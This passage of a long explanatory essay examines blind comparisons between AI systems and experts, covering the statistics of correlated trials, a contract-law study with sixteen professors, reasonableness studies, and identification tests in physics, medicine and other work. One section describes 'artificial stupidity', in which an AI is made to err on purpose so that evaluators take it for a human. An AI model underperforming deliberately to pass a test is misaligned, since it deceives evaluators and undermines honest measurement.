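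Additional trials from the same evaluators help less and less. With 16 evaluators and this correlation, the effective number of trials can never exceed 320, however many they do. Recruiting more evaluators works better: 64 people doing five trials each produce 320 trials, equivalent to about 267 independent ones. Trials that share an answer are also correlated, because everyone who reads a reply with an obvious giveaway will catch it. In the eviction design, having five people assess each case makes the rating of that case more reliable but does not increase the number of cases.

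The correction can change a published conclusion. Wang and colleagues ran a proper equivalence test, which is unusual. Their 71 participants made 852 classifications and got 450 (52.8%) right, just short of the usual threshold for beating chance. To separate skill from a habit of answering "real", the researchers used *d*′, which is zero when people cannot tell the two kinds of recording apart. They set a margin of 0.3 either side of zero. For someone with no bias towards either answer, a *d*′ of 0.3 means being right about 56% of the time. The observed *d*′ was 0.15, and the equivalence test succeeded (*p* = 0.038, below the usual limit of 0.05).

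The standard error in that test matches what one gets by treating all 852 classifications as independent, although each participant made twelve. If the correlation within participants were 0.05, the 852 classifications would carry only as much information as about 550 independent ones, the *p*-value would rise to about 0.08, and the claim of equivalence would fail. Nobody outside the team knows the true correlation, and it could be close to zero. The simulated recordings were hard to spot, but calling them "statistically equivalent" depends on assuming independence, which the researchers could have checked.

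Salinas and colleagues collected 2,918 comparisons from sixteen professors, about 182 each. If each professor's judgments had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, these would carry only as much information as about 290 independent comparisons, and the Wilson intervals around the win rates would be too narrow. The main finding still holds because all sixteen professors chose the AI systems' answers more often than their colleagues', which is strong evidence even if each professor counts as a single observation.

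### One field out of three

Feigenbaum did not say how many rounds his game needs. Suppose the organisers manage ten in each field, which is already a lot to ask of members of the National Academies. An evaluator who guesses gets eight or more right about 5.5% of the time and nine or more about 1.1% of the time, so beating chance at the 5% level takes nine correct answers.

Now suppose the machine is easy to spot, and evaluators in every field identify it 75% of the time. The chance of nine or ten correct answers out of ten is:

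10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.244

The evaluators therefore fail to beat chance in a given field about 75.6% of the time, and the machine passes that field when they do. The machine fails the whole test only if the evaluators beat chance in all three fields, which happens with probability 0.244³, or about 1.5%. A machine that experts recognise three times out of four would therefore pass Feigenbaum's test more than 98% of the time. If the rule required a pass in all three fields, the machine would still pass about 43% of the time.

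More rounds would help. With 50 in each field, evaluators would need 32 correct answers, and the same machine would pass in at least one field only about 8% of the time. But 150 rounds with elite scientists would be very expensive, and the rule would still give organisers who want the machine to pass a reason to run fewer rounds.

An equivalence test reverses that incentive. Even if an evaluator is right in exactly five rounds out of ten, the 90% interval runs from about 27% to 73%, so a machine could never show equivalence within 10 points in only ten rounds. The three attempts also increase the risk of a wrong pass, because a machine at the edge of the margin with a 5% chance of passing wrongly in one field has about a 14% chance of doing so in at least one of three. The organisers could avoid this by naming the field in advance.

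Feigenbaum meant his test as a challenge for researchers, not as a licence to practise. He required that the evaluator be unable to choose "reliably", which allows a stricter reading than the one tested here.

### From paired preferences to a ranking

Preference tests often involve more than two participants, and simple win rates can then mislead. A lawyer whose answers happened to face the weakest opponents will look better than one who drew the strongest. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each participant a single number for strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then:

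probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

With only two participants, the model just converts the win rate to another scale. Suppose evaluators prefer an AI system's advice to Lawyer A's in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are three to one, so the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Putting 1.10 back into the formula gives 75% again.

The model becomes useful when there is a third participant. Suppose evaluators prefer Lawyer B to Lawyer A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to one, or a difference in strength of about 0.41. Even if Lawyer B and the system have never been compared, the model puts the system 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69 above Lawyer B. That means odds of two to one, so the model predicts that the system would win about 67% of the time. When there are many participants and the results aren't perfectly consistent, a computer finds the strengths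 that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

This can change the order. In the experiment by Salinas and colleagues, Google's NotebookLM beat or tied with every professor head to head, but the Bradley-Terry ranking put it third, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best professor. This is probably in part because the ranking also counts comparisons between the two AI systems, and NotebookLM won only about 40% of those.

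The model uses one number for each participant's strength, whatever the kind of case. If the system is better on routine notice periods and Lawyer B is better on unsettled questions, the predicted 67% will be wrong for both kinds of case, and separate rankings would be more informative. Strengths are also relative. Adding the same amount to everyone's strength changes none of the predictions, so we can't tell from a ranking whether even the top participant is fit to advise a tenant.

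### Recognised for being better

Evaluators may recognise a machine because it is better than their colleague, a problem that Feigenbaum saw in his own test and that no number of trials can solve. Faster or tidier work can also reveal the machine.

Suppose evaluators learn that the AI system usually gives better advice than the lawyers, so they always attribute the better answer to the system. If its advice is better in 80% of cases, they identify it 80% of the time and it fails badly. Its developers then program it to make deliberate mistakes until its advice is better in only half the cases. Identification drops to 50%, a perfect pass, while its win rate in a preference test also falls from 80% to 50%. If the developers add more mistakes until its advice is better in only 30% of cases, evaluators will take it for the human 70% of the time, more often than they pick the actual lawyer.

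Making mistakes on purpose to seem human is called artificial stupidity. The Economist used the phrase about the first Loebner Prize, where the winning program made deliberate typing errors.

*BEAGLE* shows how much less competent a model can become when it is made to imitate a beginner. With ordinary instructions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved a physics programming problem in all 50 attempts, in about six steps each. To make the same model struggle as a beginner would, Wang and colleagues added controls that hid error messages at some stages and blocked selected pieces of knowledge. In one example, the simulated student could not use the standard mathematics library and made up its own sine function by dividing the angle by 90. The controlled version solved the main problem in 10% of attempts and took about 29 steps. Its realism score from an AI evaluator rose from 1.18 to 2.44 out of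 3.

The researchers intended the loss of competence because they wanted realistic students to try out teaching methods on. The equivalent in a legal test would be a system that forgets a filing deadline because busy lawyers sometimes do.

Some disguises don't do this harm. Wang and colleagues also broke their system's output into small increments, so that code appeared line by line as if someone were typing it. Participants still spotted some simulated students by their good habits, such as writing long explanatory notes in the code, which real students rarely do in a timed task. Organisers can hide speed and tidiness without making the advice worse by imposing a delay and a standard layout on everyone, as the clerk does in the eviction test. But hiding better legal reasoning would damage what they want to measure. If evaluators say they recognised the system because it found a defence that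 the lawyer had missed, the organisers should record the identification and count it in the system's favour.

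## How has AI done when lawyers compared its answers blind?

In the best-documented blind comparison in law, by Salinas and colleagues, all sixteen professors chose the AI systems' answers more often than those of their fellow professors. The comparison comes close to Volokh's Modified John Henry Test, and Reason reported the result in *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins*. There is less evidence on other legal work, and AI has not always done better.

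### Forty questions from office hours

The research team, led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School, invited all sixty professors who had taught first-year contract law from the same casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen took part, from fourteen law schools. All sixteen also co-authored the paper, and three of them wrote the casebook. Of the participants, 38% were from the fourteen top-ranked schools and 94% had tenure, compared with 22% and 83% of the sixty invited.

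Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose forty, ten of each type:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall of a case or code | Why did the court treat a shop's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? |
| Recall of doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? |
| Hypothetical | Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway. Can the winner insist on the prize? |
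| Policy | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? |

Each professor then answered ten questions that other people had written. Their instructions were to answer as if a student had caught them after class, spending no more than three minutes on each question and avoiding research.

Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all forty questions. NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both to reply as a contracts professor would, without bullet points, in 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. They took these limits from sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions.

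The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers side by side and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They had to choose even if the answers seemed equal, and they could flag either or both as harmful to learning. No professor assessed their own answers. Some of the 2,918 comparisons were between the two AI systems, and the rest were between an AI system and a professor.

### Three wins in four

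| | AI systems | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other side | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Individual win rates | 74.75% and 75.92% | 2.96% to 51.15% |
| Average rate of harm flags | 3.53% | 12.06% |
| Individual rates of harm flags | 3.41% and 3.64% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

The professors' results varied widely, and this variation matters as much as the averages. The best professor roughly tied with the AI systems, while the weakest won about 3% of comparisons. If the researchers had recruited only one professor, the same systems could have looked equal to a law professor or far better. The professor with the fewest harm flags had fewer than either system. "Harmful" meant likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, so an answer could be flagged without being wrong about the law.

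Each AI system did about equally well on every type of question. Gemini's win rate ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on recall of cases and codes. This is evidence that Gemini didn't win only by remembering more, because hypotheticals require applying a rule to new facts.

The professors who wrote the forty questions, however, labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. Sarath Sanga of Yale, a participant, explains in Stanford Law School's press release, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, that law often has no right answer and that two opposing arguments can both be good, but only ten of the questions were labelled as involving vague or unsettled law. The AI systems won on those too, though ten questions are weak support for a claim about legal judgement. The researchers could also have checked the responses to the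 24 clear questions separately for correctness, but they did not.

Access to the casebook didn't seem to help. NotebookLM had the casebook and runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini on questions the casebook could answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already have been good at first-year contract law, and that whole chapters of extra text may have made the relevant passage harder to find.

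### Length, style and content

Evaluators might prefer an AI system's answers because they are longer or smoother. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven surface features of each answer: length, structure, legal references, signs of nuance, confident tone, ease of reading, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds that an evaluator would prefer an answer.

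Length was the strongest predictor of which answer won, even though the researchers had limited the length of the AI systems' answers. Its coefficient was 0.634. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched and one was a standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale), the longer one would win about 65% of the time (odds of *e*^0.634, or about 1.9 to one). Answers that were easier to read or had more teaching devices did worse. A confident tone made no significant difference.

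The researchers also used the seven features to predict how often the AI systems would win. The systems did better than predicted, especially where the features most favoured the professor, so length and the other measured features explain only part of their lead.

The rest of the lead may come from content. In the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Nyarko says the AI systems' answers often struck him as more complete. They covered edge cases and exceptions, while the professors tended to go straight to the point. But style may also explain some of the remaining lead, because the seven measures could have missed qualities such as graceful phrasing.

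Length and substance are also hard to separate, because a sentence about an important exception makes an answer both longer and better. The working conditions favoured the machines, since a professor with three minutes to write ninety words has little time to remember exceptions, which a language model can list in seconds. These conditions resemble a conversation after class, but they are a poor test of what a professor knows. Giving a second group of professors twenty minutes and a law library would show how much of the gap was due to haste.

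### Did the professors share a standard?

To check whether the sixteen evaluators shared a professional standard or judged by personal taste, Salinas and colleagues measured how often two evaluators who saw the same comparison between Gemini and a professor chose the same answer. The rate was about 77% for policy questions, 68% for recall of cases and codes, and 65% for the other two types.

They compared these rates with the lowest agreement that was arithmetically possible, given how often evaluators had chosen Gemini, and treated the excess as evidence of a shared standard. This benchmark is too easy to beat. If evaluators choose Gemini with probability *p*, the minimum is |1 − 2*p*|, which is 50% when *p* is 0.75. But two evaluators who each chose Gemini 75% of the time, with no common view of which answers were good, would agree more often than that:

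*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

Agreement of 65% is only slightly higher than this, so it is weak evidence of a shared standard on hypotheticals and doctrine. The 77% agreement on policy questions is much stronger evidence, which is surprising because those questions had the fewest clear answers.

Another result is more direct evidence that the evaluators shared a standard. They were more likely to choose a professor's answer over an AI system's when the other evaluators had also liked that answer. The researchers also checked whether only the weaker professors preferred the AI answers. Professors whose own answers had done well were about as likely as the others to prefer AI, so there was no sign that the best of them saw flaws their colleagues had missed.

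### A language model takes over as evaluator

The professors made their choices in August 2025, and newer models had appeared by the time the paper came out in May 2026. Salinas and colleagues couldn't ask the professors for thousands more comparisons, so they used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as the evaluator.

They first tested Maverick on the 754 distinct pairs of answers that the professors had assessed. For each professor, they worked out which answer the majority of the other evaluators had preferred, then counted how often the professor and Maverick each agreed with that majority. Maverick did as well as the professor who agreed with the others most often.

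Maverick then assessed 42,652 new pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The professors came last. Nyarko said in the interview that the gap between humans and AI grows as models improve. However, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro finished below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The finding that the professors came last is more believable than the exact order of the AI systems. It agrees with what the human evaluators had already found, whereas nobody checked Maverick's choices between the newer models against a lawyer's. AI evaluators can miss differences between models that lawyers notice. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers rated OpenAI's 4.1 mini significantly above Gemini 2.0 Flash for factual accuracy, completeness and clarity, but an AI evaluator found almost no difference. On a Polish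 legal exam, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an AI evaluator's marks for legal substance differed sharply from the examiners'.

### Objections and replies

Above the Law's *Did Chat GPT Just Replace Law School Office Hours* (2026) asked whether the sample was big enough. It was big enough to show what these sixteen professors preferred, since even the one least inclined towards AI chose it 56% of the time. It is less certain that other law professors would agree, because forty-four of the sixty did not take part, and those who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually open to it. However, Nyarko says many participants had not expected AI to come close to matching professors, which is somewhat reassuring.

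The evaluators knew that AI systems were taking part, but the researchers never asked them to identify the AI answers, so the study can't show whether the systems would have passed an identification test. Nyarko said none of the professors reported being able to tell which answers came from AI. His team had deleted openings in which a model described itself as a language model, but kept phrases such as "This is a great question!" because the professors had used them too. If some evaluators recognised AI answers and disliked them for that reason, their bias wasn't strong enough to reverse the result, while a bias in favour of AI would have inflated its win rate.

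Contract law professors' preferences are still better evidence of correctness than those of the lay readers in the experiment by Schneiders and colleagues. The professors teach this material regularly, and their instructions were to consider doctrinal accuracy. An answer with an obvious mistake would probably have lost the comparison. But in trial runs a choice took about 45 seconds on average, enough time to read two short answers but not to look anything up. Audits of legal citations, by contrast, check what a model writes against the authorities themselves.

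Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* objects more broadly that the experiment left out parts of teaching. A professor can ask a follow-up question, work out why a student is confused, or hold back a neat answer so that the student has to think, but each answer in the experiment was a single short text. Boston also worries that students who all learn from systems that reproduce the profession's consensus will hear fewer of the unorthodox arguments that make some teachers valuable.

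Nyarko largely accepts the point about learning. He described an experiment in which students who had used AI on one problem gave up sooner on the next, when they had to work without it. He does not recommend adopting AI tutors wholesale, and would like to compare classes that have one with classes that don't. He is more confident that the result applies to other areas of law, since the AI systems won by similar margins on all four types of question. But he also mentioned a study of intellectual property tutoring by his colleague Lisa Ouellette, in which the models did not do as well.

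Salinas and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to what each study measures. Earlier studies often marked answers for accuracy, sometimes without any human answers for comparison, and used models that did not reason at length before replying. The results may not conflict, because an AI system can make too many mistakes for students to rely on it and still give better answers than a professor who has three minutes to respond.

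### Contracts, complaints and patents

Evidence about longer documents is weaker, and not all of it comes from blind tests. The most favourable report, Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, quotes current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta who told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patent applications in blind tests. Both companies develop AI, and conference remarks are weaker evidence than a published experiment.

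*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that a human lawyer drafted a better consumer complaint than several language models did. The client in the complaint had got food poisoning from a restaurant drink with an insect in it. The lawyer's draft received consistently high ratings for being comprehensive, accurate and persuasive. Anthropic's Claude 3 came closest, but it was weaker at fitting persuasive language to the legal issue. The study used only one expert, one complaint and models that are now old, so it doesn't show that lawyers still draft better complaints. The paper also describes an earlier study by Martin and colleagues of complaints about cryptocurrency, in which GPT models' drafts were nearly as convincing as lawyers' but less detailed.

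Nyarko described a failure that is more worrying for test designers. His team gave Claude Opus a term sheet, which summarises the main points of an investment deal, and asked it to draft the full agreements. Nyarko, who teaches contract law but doesn't specialise in venture financing, thought the output looked fine. A colleague who does called one of the documents "total trash". A panel of contracts professors might therefore have passed work that a specialist would reject.

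The team then supplied standard model documents from the venture capital industry and broke the drafting into steps. After about a week of adjustments, several experts thought the agreements were high quality. Nyarko called the exercise anecdotal, and it was not a controlled comparison with human drafts. Still, it suggests that a poor result on a long document may reflect how people set up the task as well as what the model can do.

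Some blind tests in law include no human answers. In *Thomson* (2026), 35 attorney editors wrote prompts based on their daily work, then compared anonymous answers from the developers' model, Thomson-1.0-Large, and from leading general-purpose models. Such a test can help a law firm choose between products, but it can't show that any of them matches a lawyer.

### What counts as reasonable?

Many legal questions depend on what is "reasonable", such as how quickly a shop should clean up a spill. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested whether AI models judge reasonableness as ordinary people do. They collected numerical estimates from people and models and compared them statistically, without asking anyone to choose the better answer.

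The researchers recruited 500 people online and asked about 25 quantities, including how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. About half the participants said what amount would be reasonable, and the others said what would be ideal. Twenty-six models released in 2024 and 2025 then answered the "reasonable" version of each question twenty times. The researchers told the models to reply with only a number and no reasoning.

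The two sets of estimates overlapped on most questions, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgements. Even so, the distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. To see which side tended to give higher numbers, the researchers estimated:

*P* = probability that a model's answer is higher than a person's + ½ × probability that they are equal

A value of 0.5 means that neither side tends to be higher. Only four questions produced values of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, so most of the differences were moderate. Some of the typical answers were still far apart:

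| Quantity | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

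Patel and colleagues write that the models' typical answer was never wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference on detention. They see signs in these figures that the models favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test this.

Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. American immigration law generally gives the government ninety days to remove someone after a final order, so the models' answers to the detention question may have come from that rule. Similarly, almost all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, the period some states' laws use. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A lawyer might well do the same if asked for a number without any context.

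The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. Most models gave exactly $50 as the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, while people's answers varied widely. This uniformity complicates the statistical tests, which treated about 500 answers per question as independent even though they came from only 26 models. If two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 520 answers would carry only as much information as about 50 independent ones. The medians would not change, but some of the differences reported as significant might no longer be.

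Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of other participants. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three questions. In Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), Buccafusco calls the study the start of a research agenda to track how AI's behaviour changes. The researchers plan to add more models and recruit a more diverse group of people.

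### Matching a population or matching an expert

Patel and colleagues compared models with a population, which is a different test from comparing them with an expert. To match a population, a model has to reproduce the variety of people's views as well as the typical one. If people's answers about a landlord's notice range from two hours to a week, a model that always answers 24 hours doesn't match them, even if 24 hours is the most common answer. A model can match an expert by giving the same answer every time, provided it is a good one.

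An expert legal answer may also have to disagree with most people. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports more than 10,000 simulated judgements, in which leading models reproduced lay views that depart from legal doctrine. For example, the models rated hidden fees in contracts as more enforceable than fair, and their judgements were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite lawyers. Such judgements would be useful to a court that wanted to know how consumers understand a contract, but could mislead a consumer who wanted to know whether they had to pay the fee.

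The two goals call for different evidence. A trial lawyer who wants to predict a jury's reaction should check whether a model responds as people like the jurors do, including their mistakes. The tenant who wants to know whether she owes April's rent needs a model that does well against housing lawyers. An AI system can beat every expert in a preference test, as NotebookLM nearly did with the sixteen professors, but a model that predicts what a population thinks can at best match it, because an answer wiser than people's actual views would be a bad prediction of them.

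## How has AI done against specialists in medicine, science and other work?

The contract law experiment tested only preference. Researchers in other fields have also tested whether specialists can identify AI-written work, sometimes using the same texts for both tests. Specialists are mostly poor at identifying it, with a few striking exceptions. Their preferences vary much more, often for reasons to do with the human work used for comparison.

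### Research plans in physics

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, ran both tests on one-page plans for eight research projects. An expert supplied the title, background and goal of each project. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher working on the topic wrote one plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same material. All 32 plans had the same layout, and ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human ones so that typing errors would not reveal who wrote them.

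Four of the paper's co-authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, first judged whether a person or an AI had written each plan. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

These rates correspond to about 76 correct judgements out of 96 on AI plans and 23 out of 32 on human plans, or 77% overall. But a reviewer who called every plan AI-written would have scored 75%, because AI had written three-quarters of them. The average of the two rates, about 76%, is a fairer measure because guessing would score 50% on it. The reviewers clearly did better than guessing, but they were wrong 20 of the 43 times they attributed a plan to a person.

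The reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nobody or had a timeline in round numbers. They suspected a person when it cited papers by author and year, or used odd jargon such as "donuts". Some noticed references that suggested an author from a particular institute, a clue that reviewers unfamiliar with the institute might have missed. One reviewer guessed "AI" for a plan only because they had already guessed "human" for two others.

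The reviewers then scored each plan from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. So these physicists could usually recognise a machine's plan and still thought it about as good as a colleague's. They had already judged whether each plan came from a human or an AI, which could have biased their scores, but evidently not by enough to put either group ahead.

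Results varied widely between projects despite the tie. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and AI did best against weak human plans. In the most extreme case, a project on black holes and gravitational waves, the human plan scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and AI's lead over it. Part of this is arithmetic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. If AI plans score about the same everywhere, the correlation has to be close to −1. The correlation does show that the human plans varied much more in quality than the AI plans, and that a different set of postdocs could have turned the tie into a win for either side.

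The researchers also gave the plans to newer AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both correctly identified the source of all 32, but scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the human ones. Another OpenAI system showed the same gap even though it scored the plans before judging who wrote them, so the bias didn't depend on stating the source first, though the system may still have recognised it. The human panel found a draw, but the organisers would have reported a clear win for AI if they had used only AI evaluators.

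### Surgeons, coaches and lecturers

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 identification experiments published in 2025 and 2026, on text, images and voices. Many used members of the public, but several used people who assess such material for a living:

| Evaluators | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 psychologists and psychotherapists | Replies to mental-health questions sent to newspapers | No better than chance |
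| 8 spine surgery faculty and fellows | Applicants' personal statements | Could not tell |
| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Full research manuscripts | 54% correct |
| 17 medical-school admissions readers | Applicants' personal statements | 56% correct |
| 63 university lecturers | Academic excerpts | 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts |
| 6 athletes and coaches | Half-marathon training plans | 67% correct |
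| 5 radiologists and other doctors | Reports on spine scans | 78% correct |
| 2 admissions raters for a physical therapy degree | Applicants' personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |

Ramos concludes that people in general don't distinguish AI content from human content reliably better than chance. It seems right that people can't reliably tell the two apart, but the claim that they do no better than chance is harder to support, because many of these experiments were too small to show otherwise.

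The review's own method makes this worse. It calculates a Wilson interval for each result using the number of evaluators as the sample size, however many texts each of them judged. With *n* evaluators, the interval excludes 50% only if their accuracy is above:

0.5 + 0.98/√*n*

By this standard, eight surgeons would have to be right about 85% of the time to beat chance. Two raters would have to be right 119% of the time, which no pair could achieve, so the review counts the physical therapy raters' result as no different from guessing even though they were almost never wrong. The same problem affects the study of coaches and athletes, which the review treats as evidence that people can't tell the difference, although the participants were right two-thirds of the time.

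Counting evaluators instead of judgements is a cautious way to allow for the correlation between one person's judgements. Two raters are good evidence that some people can do this, though poor evidence about admissions staff everywhere. Goodman and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also found that the two agreed almost perfectly, which would be very unlikely if they had been guessing. The medical-school readers judged the same kind of document and were right only 56% of the time, so the type of text can't explain the difference by itself. The wording of the prompts, the model or the raters' experience might explain it.

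Reading more text doesn't seem to have helped. The oral surgeons had whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words and did worse than the lecturers, who had excerpts. Questioning exposed the machine in the conversation experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but none of these evaluators could question the author.

### Exam scripts that nobody was checking

In nearly all of those experiments, evaluators knew that some of the texts came from AI. In an earlier and better-known experiment, published in PLOS ONE in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students at the University of Reading, without telling the markers. The exams were unsupervised online assessments in undergraduate psychology. The markers failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts, which on average earned higher grades than those of real students, except in the final-year module.

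A major strength of this Turing test is that the markers were doing their ordinary job, so they behaved as they normally would. Its limit is that the AI was compared with undergraduates, and a script that passes for a good second-year student's is not evidence of professional competence.

There are two possible explanations for the 94%. The markers might have recognised the scripts if they had thought to look, or they might have been unable to recognise them even then. A later experiment by Kober and colleagues, included in the review by Ramos, supports the first explanation. Participants chatted with a partner by text, and those warned that it might be a chatbot identified their partner correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. The sample was only 21 women, though, and a live chat offers clues that a script doesn't.

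The results for the 63 lecturers in the table, whom Fiedler and Döpke tested, suggest instead that a warning may make markers more suspicious without making their suspicions very useful. The lecturers knew they were looking for AI texts, but they missed 43% of them and wrongly suspected 36% of the human ones. If lecturers with those error rates marked 100 scripts, five of them written by AI, they would catch about three of the five and suspect about 34 honest students.

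### Typed consultations with a doctor

Turing's game lets the inquirer follow up on an answer, which is impossible when reading finished scripts. The closest thing to this game in medicine is Google's test of AMIE, a language model the company trained to interview and diagnose patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 invented cases.

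Trained actors played the patients. Each actor had two typed conversations about the same case, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each listed possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. The actors rated the conversations, and three specialists in the relevant field rated both the conversations and the plans. The study was a preference test that also checked correctness, and the paper does not report whether the raters could tell which was AMIE.

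The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 measures. They found no significant difference on the other two, which were whether it made up facts and whether it referred patients appropriately. The actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the text format may have put the doctors at a disadvantage. Physicians take histories in person, by phone or by video, and mostly use text for small matters such as repeat prescriptions. Those in the experiment had two practice sessions in the chat window, while AMIE had been trained for this kind of conversation. They also couldn't use tone of voice or see a patient's expression. AMIE's replies were much longer and more neatly structured, which may have made it seem to spend more time on the patient.

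These are good reasons to doubt the empathy ratings, but they explain the diagnostic results less convincingly. AMIE was more likely than the physicians to list the true condition first, and more likely to include it in the top two, the top three and so on up to the top ten. The comparisons of longer lists are a little unfair, because AMIE always gave ten possibilities and the physicians gave about five on average, but the length of a list doesn't affect whether its first entry is right.

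The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations. It did about as well as it had with its own conversations, according to an automated scorer, and better than the physicians. So the physicians had collected the information they needed, even while typing in an unfamiliar chat window, but drew weaker conclusions from it. Typing may have distracted them from thinking.

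Two other features of the cases probably favoured AMIE. Only ten of the 159 involved a patient with nothing new and worrying to find, whereas most of a primary care physician's work is ruling disease out. Always suggesting ten diagnoses hurts a system's results less when nearly every patient is ill. The patients were also played by cooperative actors, who don't represent people with little command of English. Such patients are common enough in real clinics, and AMIE was less accurate with them in separate simulations.

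The experiment also compared AMIE with generalists across six specialties, so it can't show that AMIE would match a cardiologist on cardiac cases. MYCIN's evaluation did compare it with infectious-disease specialists in their own field, but only on written cases.

### Advice for couples

Therapy is harder to test blind because much of its value comes from a relationship built over months. Hatch and colleagues, in PLOS Mental Health (2025), tested a small part of therapy by asking 830 people to read replies that therapists and ChatGPT had written to short descriptions of couples' problems. The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling which were which, and they rated ChatGPT's replies higher on qualities that therapists value, such as empathy and cultural competence.

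The readers were lay people, so their ratings show whether a reply made a good impression, but not whether it would help a couple or whether it missed signs of abuse. The couples were fictional, so no one could follow them up.

In a related experiment, Franke and colleagues asked the 45 clinicians in the table above whether mental health advice came from AI or from experts, and the clinicians couldn't tell. Clinicians are the right people to judge such advice, but they were asked only to identify its source. Their answers suggest that the AI at least matched the experts' style, but its advice could still have been good or bad. Asking therapists which advice they prefer, on cases with a known danger in them, would fill the gap between these two experiments.

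### A day's work in 44 occupations

Most of the texts so far took a person minutes or at most a few hours to write. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, tested longer jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their own work into tasks, with the files needed to do them. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including law, and take a person about seven hours on average. The finished work might be a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document.

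Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the unlabeled work of the human expert and the models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, versus about 45 seconds in the trial runs of the contract law experiment. These evaluators had time to check figures and open the source files.

Graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human or better in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that won as often as it lost would score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, a model that won 40% of comparisons, lost 40% and tied the rest would score 60%.

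The sample is also small. The main results come from 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Each model tried every task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt. A model's record in law therefore rests on 45 comparisons, but because they cover only five tasks, they provide far less evidence than 45 independent comparisons would. *GDPval* is weak evidence about lawyers, though it is good evidence about professional work on a computer in general.

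The blinding was imperfect too. OpenAI's models overused dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues chose not to edit these signs out. Professionals who disliked AI could have marked down work they recognized as AI-written, but there is no measure of how many recognized it.

What happened when the models lost is more informative than the average. Other professionals looked again at the cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a person's:

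| Second opinion on GPT-5's losses | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's work was actually better | 23% |
| Acceptable, but the human's was better | About 48% |
| Bad and unusable | About 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |

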